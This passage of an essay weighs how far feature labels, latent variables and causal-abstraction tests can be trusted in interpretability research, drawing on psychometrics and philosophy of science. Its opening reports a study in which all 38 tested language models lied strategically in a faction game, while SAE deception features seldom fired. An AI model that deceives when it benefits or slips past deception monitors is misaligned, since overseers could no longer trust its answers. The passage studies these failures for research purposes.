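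The hardest part is knowing which cases are deceptive without relying on the feature. A researcher can ask a network the same question twice, once when a false answer would not benefit it and once when it would. If only the first answer is correct, the network probably had the information, but something other than an intention to deceive might explain the false answer. Telling a network to lie gives clear labels, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* questions whether a network that plays a deceptive character on request has deceptive intent or is just following instructions.

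Existing labels have done badly even on easier tests. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested 38 language networks in a game where players benefit from lying about their faction, and all 38 lied. In the networks with available SAEs, features with automatic labels about deception were seldom active during these lies, so monitoring them would have missed most of the deception. Strengthening or weakening these features didn't stop the lying either.

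### Are representations real?

Philosophers disagree about what kind of claim researchers make when they apply a label, even one that passes such tests. Some hold that neuroscience has already settled the question for brains. Thomson and Piccinini argued in 2018 that neuroscientists routinely observe neural representations. Nanay argued in 2022 that we should believe in mental representations because scientists can manipulate them, which is the reason Hacking gave for believing in electrons.

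Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, rejects both arguments. An electrode may let a scientist observe a neuron's activity, but not all neural activity represents something. By Thomson and Piccinini's own criteria, a representation must have a content and play a suitable role in guiding behaviour, and a recording does not show that the activity meets either criterion. Drayson also argues that the manipulations depend on theory in a way that Hacking's entity realism doesn't allow. Such experiments can still support theories that posit representations, and she thinks we should believe in representations to the extent that those theories are well supported.

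Drayson limits her argument to living brains, but the distinction is at least as clear in a network. Anyone with the weights can compute the activation of the layer 29 feature. The claim that the feature represents coffee was a theory about those numbers, and evidence about coffins counted against it.

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, thinks philosophers can explain how the concept of representation is useful to science without first defining it. He says it lets researchers use the structure of something familiar to model how an unfamiliar system works. His example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships. To say that its pin and slot represent an irregularity in the moon's motion is to use the moon as a model of the device. That model can be wrong, because the positions of the pin and slot may not correspond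 to the moon's motion. Richmond calls his account realist and holds that representational explanations help us understand a system's actual causal structure.

By this standard, "coffee" is a poor model of the layer 29 feature, because it leads us to expect the wrong causes and effects. Richmond's approach avoids disputes over whether misrepresentation belongs in the definition of representation. But if two models fit equally well, it gives less guidance than Harding's conditions about which one describes what the system represents.

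Both approaches so far allow us to ask what a single state represents. Holists about meaning hold that a word has its meaning only through its relations to other words. Language networks seem to suit this view because they place words with similar meanings close together. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to suggest the opposite, that the meaning of "king" might be built from separate features such as "royal" and "masculine".

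*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* argues against treating the features found by a sparse auto-encoder (SAE) as building blocks of meaning. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips will be interchangeable, and combining them will reproduce the words, but the strips are not parts of the words' meanings. Similarly, an SAE's ability to rebuild an activation from features does not show that those features are the activation's units of meaning. A larger dictionary of features does not solve the problem, because it may give a combination such as "blue square" its own feature.

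The paper instead proposes placing features and words in one network of similarities. Calling a feature "coffee" would then be a claim about its neighbours, for example that it is closer to "espresso" than to "coffin". This makes sense of the five coffee features in layer 18, whose labels are not very informative on their own. An old objection to holism is that two words can be close in one space and far apart in another, so someone has to decide which space counts. The paper responds by comparing nearest neighbours. Two spaces capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same neighbours in both.

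This is a view about linguistic meaning, and similarity alone does not satisfy Harding's use condition, because a direction could have all the right neighbours and still have no effect on what the network does. To explain behaviour, a holist would have to include a feature's effects among the relations that give it its meaning.

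## Latent variables and the validation of constructs

Psychologists faced the labelling problem long before SAEs existed. In 1904 Charles Spearman compared how accurately children judged pitch, brightness and weight, and found that those who did well at one tended to do well at the others. Zhao's *Measuring the non-existent* recounts that Spearman took this as conclusive evidence that intelligence is an innate characteristic of people. He called the unobserved variable behind his argument "general intelligence", which psychologists now shorten to *g*.

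### The one-factor model

Spearman's method, *factor analysis*, explains correlations between test scores by means of a latent variable, or *factor*. In the simplest case there is one factor, and each score is a multiple of it plus an error:

$$x_i=\lambda_i\theta+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's score on test $i$ and $\theta$ is their level on the factor. The *loading* $\lambda_i$ says how strongly the test depends on the factor. The error $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else, including luck and any skill that only this test needs. Let the scores and the factor each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that the errors are unrelated to the factor and to one another. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the three correlations are

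$$0.8\times0.7=0.56,\qquad 0.8\times0.6=0.48,\qquad 0.7\times0.6=0.42.$$

Researchers have to work backwards, because they observe only the correlations. The first loading is $\sqrt{0.56\times0.48/0.42}=0.8$, and the other two follow in the same way. But three loadings can reproduce many sets of three correlations exactly, so a perfect fit to three tests is hardly evidence of anything. A fourth test makes the model easier to refute. If its loading is 0.5, its correlations with the others are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and the model requires three products to be equal:

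$$0.56\times0.30=0.48\times0.35=0.40\times0.42=0.168.$$

Spearman used this condition to test his model. The model also implies that once we know someone's level on the factor, their score on one test doesn't help us predict their score on another. Wesley Salmon's common causes, such as the bad fish in the example of the two diners, have the same property, so the factor can look like a common cause.

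### The same correlations without a common cause

Godfrey Thomson showed that this reading is optional. In his sampling model the mind contains a large number of small, unrelated elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Suppose there are 10,000 elements of equal importance, and three tests use 6,400, 4,900 and 3,600 of them. The first two tests will share about $10{,}000\times0.64\times0.49=3{,}136$ elements, so their correlation is

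$$\frac{3{,}136}{\sqrt{6{,}400\times4{,}900}}=0.56.$$

The other two correlations are 0.48 and 0.42, exactly as in the one-factor model, although no single element affects every test a person might take. Revelle (2024) writes in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* that the intelligence researcher Ian Deary and his collaborators revived Thomson's theory in 2009 as a plausible alternative to Spearman's.

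In the mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another to grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out new words. Let $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$ be the levels that three abilities would reach on their own, unrelated to one another and equally variable. If each ability also gains a fifth of the level of each of the others, growth stops when

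$$x_1=K_1+0.2\,(x_2+x_3),$$

and likewise for $x_2$ and $x_3$. Solving the three equations makes $x_1$ proportional to $4K_1+K_2+K_3$ and $x_2$ proportional to $K_1+4K_2+K_3$. The variance of each is then proportional to $16+1+1=18$ and their covariance to $4+4+1=9$, which gives a correlation of 0.5. A one-factor model with three loadings of 0.71 fits perfectly, and there is still no factor.

Borsboom, a psychometrician who once defended the common-cause reading, describes a similar result for tests with right and wrong answers. In the Rasch model, a standard model for such tests, the chance of a right answer depends only on a person's ability minus the question's difficulty. A set of questions that all influence one another equally produces the same statistics as the Rasch model.

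An experiment could distinguish between the accounts even though correlations cannot. In the mutualism example, raising $K_1$ by 1 raises the second ability by about 0.28. In the one-factor model, improving a skill that only the first test needs would not change the other scores. In practice, it is hard to improve only that skill, because coaching someone for one test may also improve their concentration or exam technique.

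Causation can also run from the measured variables to the construct. *Socioeconomic status*, for example, is a combination of things such as education, income, occupation and neighbourhood, so a pay rise improves someone's status rather than resulting from it. *Formative and Reflective Models* argues that fitting a Rasch model cannot show whether a construct is a composite like this or a latent cause, because the model describes only associations.

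Even if differences between people have a real common cause, that cause may not work the same way in each person. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden imagine that people at a given level of intelligence have a 0.7 probability of answering some question correctly. This could mean that each of them has a 70% chance, or that 70% of them always get it right and the rest never do. The usual data, from one sitting per person, fit both possibilities equally well. Borsboom and his co-authors conclude that a model of differences between people provides almost no information about how any one person arrives at an answer.

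### Rotation

With two or more factors there is a further problem, which would remain even if the number of factors were beyond dispute. Suppose two verbal tests and two spatial tests have these loadings:

| Tests | Verbal factor | Spatial factor | General factor | Contrast factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two verbal tests | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Two spatial tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 | −0.42 |

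The first pair of factors represents verbal ability and spatial ability separately. The second represents a general ability and a leaning towards words or towards shapes. The correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. For a verbal and a spatial test, this is $0.07+0.07=0.14$ with the first pair and $0.32-0.18=0.14$ with the second. For two tests of the same kind, it is 0.50 with either pair.

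Geometrically, each test is a point, its loadings are its coordinates, and the second description turns the axes by 45 degrees. If $\Lambda$ is the table of loadings and $R$ is any rotation, then

$$(\Lambda R)(\Lambda R)^{\top}=\Lambda RR^{\top}\Lambda^{\top}=\Lambda\Lambda^{\top},$$

so the implied correlations do not change, and there are infinitely many descriptions to choose from. Psychologists usually prefer axes on which each test has one large loading and several small ones. An SAE's penalty does a comparable job, since it favours directions that describe each activation with few strengths. Either preference picks out a set of axes, but someone still has to argue that the mind or the network is organised along them. For SAEs, *Understanding AI from the Inside* advises researchers to present the features as one valid approximate decomposition and not as the true features. Revelle says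 something similar of factors, which he calls "convenient fictions".

Borsboom (2006) explains in *The Attack of the Psychometricians* that much of the support for the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion and neuroticism, came from principal components, which are just weighted sums of the scores. A weighted sum cannot cause the scores it is made of, yet leading researchers described the five traits as biologically based tendencies that cause behaviour. When they tested an actual five-factor model in 1996, it fitted badly, and they blamed the method of testing. They may have had a point about how strict such tests are.

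### What makes a test valid?

If fit is not enough, psychologists need some other reason to think that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its standing from a *nomological network*, a web of laws and correlations that ties it to other constructs and to things people can observe. A theory of anxiety might imply that scores on an anxiety test rise before an exam, fall after a sedative, go with poor sleep and have little to do with vocabulary. Each confirmed prediction supports both the test and the theory. High correlations don't always support a test, because what counts as support depends on the theory. If an anxiety test gave the same score the night before an exam and a week after it, that would be a reason to doubt the test.

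In practice these webs have been thin. By 1980 Cronbach was complaining that a typical validation report was "an unordered array of correlations" with no argument to connect them. Borsboom objects that few if any psychological terms have a web rich enough to pick out a single construct. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, replies that the fault lies in how psychologists have applied the idea, since it is hard to get the same people to take dozens of tests. That answers the complaint about thinness, but a richer web would still leave open whether one thing or several occupy the construct's place in it, just as Thomson's model leaves the question open for *g*.

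Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because heat makes mercury expand. Correlation alone is not enough. A calendar predicts the temperature fairly well, but it is not a valid measure of temperature because changes in temperature do not change the date.

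Their earlier paper argues that psychologists who use latent variables are committed to realism, whether or not they accept it. Researchers treat a weighted sum of scores as an *estimate* of the latent variable, and an estimate has to be of something. If extraversion were just the sum of the answers, the sum could never be inaccurate. Peterson disagrees in *Methodological empiricism*, defending the choice of such models on grounds that don't depend on realism. An empiricist can say that the "something" is the score a person would get on a much longer test. This gives "estimate" a meaning but abandons the claim that extraversion explains behavior such as going to parties.

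The more damaging objection, which Klaas Sijtsma pressed in 2006, is that hardly any psychological attribute meets the causal standard. He regards latent variables as summaries of patterns in the data, and psychological attributes as principles that say which kinds of behaviour "hang together". Borsboom spent years trying to work out how general intelligence (*g*) could cause someone's answer to "Who wrote the *Iliad*?" and reports that he has "to admit defeat" for broad constructs such as intelligence and neuroticism. He still thinks the causal account works for narrower ones. Success at recalling 2, 6, 4, 7, 2 while counting backwards, for example, plausibly depends on working memory. His concession reduces the number of constructs that meet the standard but doesn't weaken the standard itself, because being unable to say how *g* produces an answer is a reason to doubt that *g* is a cause,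 not to loosen the definition of "cause".

Sijtsma's summary of behaviours does not explain why they occur together. Borsboom now offers an explanation in support of Sijtsma's position, which is that symptoms can cause one another. People who sleep badly get tired, tired people do less, and doing less lowers their mood. "Depression" would then name the whole network of symptoms, and a depression questionnaire would be valid if its questions covered the right ones. Psychologists usually take strong agreement among the questions as a sign of precise measurement, but on this account it may only show that the symptoms are tightly connected.

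Zhao wants to reverse the usual order of reasoning. Realists start with a valid test and infer that the construct exists, because its existence best explains the test's validity. Zhao replies that people mostly judge tests by whether they serve a purpose. A company can find out whether a customer-satisfaction survey helps raise profits without deciding whether each customer has an objective quantity of satisfaction. On this "validity-first" approach, researchers begin with tests that work for particular uses, then build theories that unify several of them. They consider believing in a construct only if such a theory proves powerful.

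A test can become less useful even when the construct it is supposed to measure hasn't changed. Zhao borrows an example from the educational researcher Lorrie Shepard, in which students preparing for medical school replace humanities courses with science courses to raise their admission-test scores. The test then becomes worse at predicting who will do well, although its questions are the same. Borsboom and Keith Markus worry that such a loose notion of validity gives up on knowledge of the world. Zhao replies that this knowledge comes later, from the theory, and that it is safer to demand strong evidence for strong claims than to make existence part of the definition of "valid". That seems right as a rule about evidence. But a realist who says that *g* exists is making the strong claim, and Borsboom and colleagues give the best account of what would have to be true for it to hold.

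### Convergent and discriminant validity

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske gave psychologists a practical way of checking part of a nomological network in 1959. Their *multitrait-multimethod table* compares at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. Here is an invented one for sociability and diligence, which people rate in themselves and which their friends also rate:

| | Sociability, self | Diligence, self | Sociability, friend | Diligence, friend |
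|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sociability, self** | (0.85) | | | |
| **Diligence, self** | 0.35 | (0.80) | | |
| **Sociability, friend** | 0.55 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| **Diligence, friend** | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | (0.75) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how consistent each measure is with itself. *Convergent validity* means that different methods agree about the same trait, as they do here, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.50. Unreliable measurement lowers such correlations. Spearman's correction divides 0.55 by $\sqrt{0.85\times0.80}$, which suggests that perfectly reliable ratings would correlate at about 0.67.

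*Discriminant validity* means that measures of different traits correlate only weakly. Sociability and diligence correlate at 0.10 and 0.15 when a different person rates each trait, but at 0.35 and 0.40 when the same person rates both, presumably because some people give everyone high marks, including themselves. The method therefore has an effect, but a smaller one than the trait, since different people's ratings of the same trait correlate at 0.55 and 0.50.

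Suppose instead that the two self-ratings had correlated with each other at 0.70, and each had correlated with the friends' ratings of the same trait at only 0.30. The questionnaire would be just as reliable, but it would mostly measure how favourably people describe themselves. A psychologist who looked only at the agreement between methods would see two correlations of 0.30 and might count them as modest support for two traits.

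Revelle cites a 1952 report by John Carroll on five personality dimensions, each measured by self-ratings, test questions, and peer ratings. Scores for the same trait from different methods correlated more closely than scores for different traits from the same method. This is good evidence that the scores reflect something about the person and not just the method, but it doesn't settle whether each trait is a single cause or a set of connected habits.

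### Grading the features in a network

Mechanistic Validity is a website that applies standards like these to claims about the insides of neural networks. It names no authors or institution, and one of its pages gives 16 May 2026 as the date of its last update. Its pages contradict each other. *The Five Validity Types* says that no published work has reached the top grade, "Validated", while *Case Studies* gives two results that grade, and the order of the two middle grades differs between pages. The site's grades therefore carry no authority of their own, and only the reasons behind them are worth considering. Many of those reasons are widely shared. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), for example, asks whether anyone has tested a proposed circuit by intervention, compared it with a null baseline and found it again with other random seeds.

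Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sets out five grades, which the list of case studies applies to some familiar results:

| Grade | Main requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined claim, a prediction that could fail, and a measurement | SAE features, probe results |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the thing changes behaviour more than removing a random part of the same size | Othello board |
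| Mechanistically supported | It is also enough to produce the behaviour, and removing it leaves other behaviour mostly intact | None listed |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree | Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences |
| Validated within scope | Every component is explained, and a new numerical prediction has come true | Modular addition |

A claim's weakest kind of evidence determines its grade, so impressive steering results cannot make up for unreliable measurement. This strictness is sensible, but the grades can still be too generous. For example, according to the site, every weight matrix in the modular addition case has an explanation, but researchers have since revised the account of how those networks combine the two angles.

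Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on SAE features grades most of them "Proposed" and the strongest as close to "Causally suggestive". It lists what a feature's label predicts and finds a thin nomological network. The label predicts that the feature will be active on matching text, but such activity is circular evidence when the label came from the same text. Steering sometimes has the expected effect, and the feature's direction sometimes favours the expected words in the output. Researchers have rarely checked whether the feature stays inactive on related text that does not match, or whether another method finds the same feature.

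Templeton and colleagues did test specificity, which the case study marks as untested. They had an automated grader compare random SAE features with random neurons, and the features were significantly more specific. But a feature can be more specific than a neuron without being specific enough for its name. Ronge and colleagues came closer to a proper discriminant test when they compared five coffee features, most of which failed. Across runs with different seeds, about half the features in GPT-2 reappeared nearly every time, which is better than the site's general verdict of "weak" but leaves the other half in doubt.

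The case study also draws up a multitrait-multimethod table for an SAE feature. The methods are two SAEs with different seeds, a probe, and an analysis of the network's weights, but the study fills in only the comparison between the two SAEs. Because the table includes only one concept, even a complete version would test convergence but not discrimination.

A better table would include coffee and tea, each measured by an SAE feature and by a probe on the same passages. A correlation of 0.7 between the two coffee measures would not show that they measure coffee specifically if the SAE's coffee and tea features correlated at 0.8, because both features might be responding to hot drinks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* asks for evidence that separates a feature from its neighbours, because a description that predicts one feature's activity may fit unrelated features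 too.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) offers a less demanding check. A language model writes some passages that should activate a feature according to its description and others that should not, and the score is the difference in average activation between the two sets. For a label such as "drinks", the score depends heavily on whether the second set covers a related topic, such as soup, or an unrelated one, such as spreadsheets.

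### Testing what a network can do

Labels such as "reasoning" raise the same questions about a whole network. Researchers usually assess reasoning with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks, but Freiesleben argues that a high score means little until someone has said how reasoning relates to other abilities. He considers Borsboom's causal standard too demanding here. Research on the internal workings of networks has mostly explained narrow concepts and skills, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, and nobody has traced anything as broad as reasoning to an internal cause. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane judge whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score, but Freiesleben objects that this approach offers little help in saying what reasoning is.

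He therefore recommends drawing up a nomological network before writing any tests, and suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory has three levels: narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13; broad abilities, such as reasoning, which these tasks make up; and a general factor, which causes the broad abilities to correlate. A benchmark made only of number sequences would leave out most of what the theory counts as reasoning. If a model did well on it but badly on logic puzzles and planning, calling its score a measure of reasoning would overstate what the benchmark tests.

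This theory describes people, and Freiesleben accepts that abilities found together in people may occur separately in networks, which would give networks a different web. He still starts from the human web because readers will take "reasoning" to mean what it means for a person and will expect the abilities that usually come with it. If networks lack those abilities, researchers will at least have learned that the word misleads.

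The rival explanations of *g* apply to networks too. Suppose someone tests a hundred networks and finds that those with high scores on one task have high scores on most others. A general reasoning ability would explain this, but so would some networks being larger and having trained on more text. The correlations also would not show what any one network does when it reasons, just as the figure of 0.7 did not show how John himself would answer.

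## Matching structure, and why too many structures match

Spearman's general factor and the mutualism model describe different things in the mind, yet they can produce the same table of correlations. Physics also has pairs of theories that posit different things but share their equations. *Structural realism* is the view that this shared structure is what science gets right.

John Worrall introduced the idea into current philosophy of science in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, he wanted "the best of both worlds", taking seriously both the no-miracles argument and the history of successful theories that scientists later abandoned. His main example was light. Augustin Fresnel treated light as a vibration in an elastic solid ether and worked out how much of it a surface reflects. James Clerk Maxwell's theory describes light as a disturbance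 in the electromagnetic field and gives the same equations. For light that meets a surface head-on, the reflected fraction is

$$\left(\frac{n_1-n_2}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the refractive indices of the two materials. Air has an index of about 1 and glass about 1.5, so a pane reflects $(0.5/2.5)^2=4\%$ at its front surface, whether or not there is an ether. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure.

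Someone who wants to believe only in a theory's structure can replace each theoretical term with "something", a method that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. "The ether vibrates across the direction of the ray" becomes "something vibrates across the direction of the ray". Replacing the relation between vibration and ray in the same way leaves "something stands in some relation to the ray". The result keeps the pattern without specifying what fills it.

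### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman argued, against an earlier version of this view by Bertrand Russell, that such claims say almost nothing. Suppose a theory says that three unobserved things exist and that some relation puts them in order. Now take a spoon, a candle and a stamp. In mathematics a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, so we can write one down:

$$\{(\text{spoon},\text{candle}),\ (\text{candle},\text{stamp}),\ (\text{spoon},\text{stamp})\}.$$

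This relation puts the three objects in order, so the theory is true of them, as it would be of any three planets. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, so there are $2^9=512$ relations among them. Six of these are orders of this kind, and the rest include every other structure that one relation can give to three things. We therefore learn only that there are three things when we learn that some relation puts them in order.

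A scientific theory also has observable consequences, and those can still be false. But if the structural realist adds only that unspecified relations hold among unobserved things, the result is little more than van Fraassen's empirical adequacy plus a claim about how many unobserved things there are.

The natural reply is to restrict the relations. If, according to the theory, *weight* puts the objects in the order spoon, candle, stamp, we can weigh them and may find that the candle is the heaviest. The claim is now informative, but it is no longer about structure alone, because it depends on which relations count as real.

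*Relational Observables, Quiddities, and Structural Realism* (2025) proposes relations that concern what is possible or necessary. It also treats observable things as inseparable from their place in the structure, so nobody can keep them fixed while replacing everything else with "something". Newman's objection then cannot arise in its usual form, though the paper allows that related ones might. The paper adds that describing structure with mathematical models, as most structural realists now do, may not avoid the problem, because with enough objects one can define relations that fit the model.

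### Does a rock compute?

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 made a similar argument about computation. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A, B, A, B, over four seconds. A rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states in that time, $r_1$ to $r_4$. If we label $r_1$ and $r_3$ "A" and $r_2$ and $r_4$ "B", the rock has gone through the program's states in order. With other labels, it has gone through A, A, B, B. If such a labeling were enough for a system to carry out a computation, almost any physical system would carry out almost any computation, and saying that a brain or a network does so would be uninformative.

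David Chalmers answered in 1996 that the match must also cover what the system would have done in other circumstances. Suppose the program moves from A to B only if someone presses a button. The labels on the rock don't specify what it would have done without the press. Chalmers also required separate parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the system. These conditions exclude the rock, at least under the labels above.

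### Testing whether a network follows an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* makes Chalmers's requirement precise enough to test on a neural network. Geiger and colleagues propose it as an account of what it is for any system to carry out a computation. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm, $\tau$ a translation from the network's states into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ a translation between interventions. The algorithm abstracts the network if

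$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i))=\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that the translation covers. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm.

The puzzle with two shapes and two faces shows how this works. Its algorithm answers "yes" when $S$ (whether the shapes match) equals $F$ (whether the faces match). To the pair of neurons that compared the faces, we can add a pair that compares the shapes, with every input either 0 or 1:

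$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3),$$

and the network answers "yes" if $h_1+h_2=h_3+h_4$. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together hold $S$, with $S=1$ when both are zero, and that $h_3$ and $h_4$ hold $F$ in the same way.

An *interchange intervention* is a patch whose result the algorithm has predicted in advance:

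1. Run a base input, such as $(1,1,1,1)$. Both pairs match, all four neurons are at zero, and the answer is "yes".
2. Run a source input, such as $(1,0,1,1)$. The shapes differ, and the neurons are $(1,0,0,0)$.
3. Copy $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source into the base run. The neurons become $(1,0,0,0)$, and the network answers "no".
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. It now has $S=0$ and $F=1$, so it also answers "no".

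*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the fraction of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. The 16 inputs give 256 pairs of base and source, and the network and algorithm agree on all of them, so the accuracy is 100%. If we had guessed that $h_1$ alone holds $S$, the accuracy would have been about 66%. For example, when the source is $(0,1,1,1)$, $h_1$ is zero even though the shapes differ, so copying it changes nothing.

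Trained networks rarely store their variables in separate neurons. Suppose a network's activation is $(S+F,\ S-F)$. Copying either number would mix the two variables. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, as with the factors of an intelligence test, the coordinates become $(\sqrt2\,S,\ \sqrt2\,F)$, and we can swap one variable without changing the other. For example, a base with $S=F=1$ has activation $(2,0)$, and a source with $S=F=0$ has activation $(0,0)$. Replacing the base's first rotated coordinate with the source's and turning the axes back gives $(1,-1)$, which is the activation for $S=0$ and $F=1$.

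*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the usual method, *distributed alignment search*, which rotates both activations, swaps part of one into the other and rotates the result back. Researchers train the rotation so that the network agrees with the algorithm as often as possible. In a network that had learned the same-or-different puzzle, Geiger and his co-workers found no match between the algorithm and groups of neurons, but found one after a rotation.

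### Any network, any algorithm

Rotations may be too restrictive. For example, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that small networks trained to repeat a sequence encoded each symbol in an activation's direction and the symbol's position in the activation's size. Finding variables like these requires a more flexible map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, the test is worthless. Their theorem has five assumptions:

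1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has a neuron for each step of the algorithm, in the right order, and at least one left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

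If these assumptions hold, every algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network, as long as the interventions only copy values that some input could produce. Sutter and his co-authors show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for language networks with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but they argue that it seems to hold in practice.

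The map in the proof works much like Newman's made-up relation. Imagine a network that has memorised the answers to the shapes-and-faces puzzle and never compares anything. Each input still produces its own activation, so the map can identify the input from the activation, calculate $S$ and $F$, and write them into two slots, with a third slot to identify the input. When a researcher changes $S$ in the first slot, the three slots hold a combination that no input produces. The map can translate that combination back into any unused activation, so whoever builds the map can choose one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Every swap then succeeds, although the comparison takes place only in the map.

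A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. They tested language networks from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million weights, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With the most complex map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% even on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

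On small networks for the same-or-different puzzle, accuracy was above 80% even with random weights, so the method fails its null test when the maps are this flexible.

Simpler maps did work better as training progressed. The 410-million-weight network began to solve the names task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers succeeded only later, and a rotation came close only when the network was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues say this pattern inclines them to believe that the network stores the variable linearly, but they cannot justify the inference formally. One reason for caution is that even the linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the network, so the maps may have been learning part of the task.

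### One small network, thousands of explanations

Unwanted matches can arise even without a complicated map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They asked whether mechanistic explanations are *identifiable*. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if only one value fits the data and the assumptions. The equation $a+b=10$ does not identify $a$, but adding $a-b=2$ does.

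Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler logical operations. One method checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first check is true. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check is true. The two methods always give the same output, but when both inputs are 1, both checks are true in the first method and false in the second.

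Méloux and his co-authors first ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 parts, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logical operation, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. A neuron can have several interpretations because its activation is a number, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which it counts as 1 rather than 0. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.4 when only one is on, and 0.9 when both are on. It computes "at least one is on" with a cutoff of 0.2 and "both are on" with a cutoff of 0.6.

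They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with 100% accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. Together with the circuit readings, that makes about 45,700 explanations of a network with only six hidden neurons.

The total probably exaggerates the disagreement. Two circuits may differ only by a neuron that has no effect, and a neuron whose activation rises from 0 to 0.4 to 0.9 does distinguish all three cases. However, the two algorithms that passed the interchange test describe different intermediate steps, so that result does not depend on how one counts explanations. The search also missed some explanations because, when interpreting circuits, it did not allow a logical operation to be spread over several neurons.

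Méloux and colleagues found many more explanations in larger networks. When they increased the neurons in each hidden layer from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the search left out circuits that used most of the network.

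Training a network on several logical operations at once instead reduced the number of explanations. The number fell as the tasks increased from one to four, then did not change significantly. A large language model has far more neurons than these networks but also does far more tasks, so the toy results don't show whether it would have more explanations or fewer. The only larger network tested distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

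### Allowing only linear maps

Researchers most often limit the map by allowing only rotations or other linear maps, which cannot hide a lookup table. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps still leave a loophole. A *parasite feature* joins a direction that carries some information to an unrelated direction that controls the output.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first, $g$, is $-1$ if a sentence is about a man and $1$ if it is about a woman. The second, $v$, controls the verb, which is singular if $v$ is negative and plural if it is positive. For a sentence about one man the activation is $(-1,-2)$, and for one woman it is $(1,-2)$. The network correctly writes "is" for both. Now describe the same activations by

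$$z=g,\qquad w=v-2g.$$

The man's sentence becomes $z=-1$, $w=0$. If we copy $z=1$ from the woman's sentence and translate back, we get $g=1$ and $v=w+2g=2$, and the network writes "are". The map created this link between $g$ and $v$, which makes it look as if the network makes verbs plural for women.

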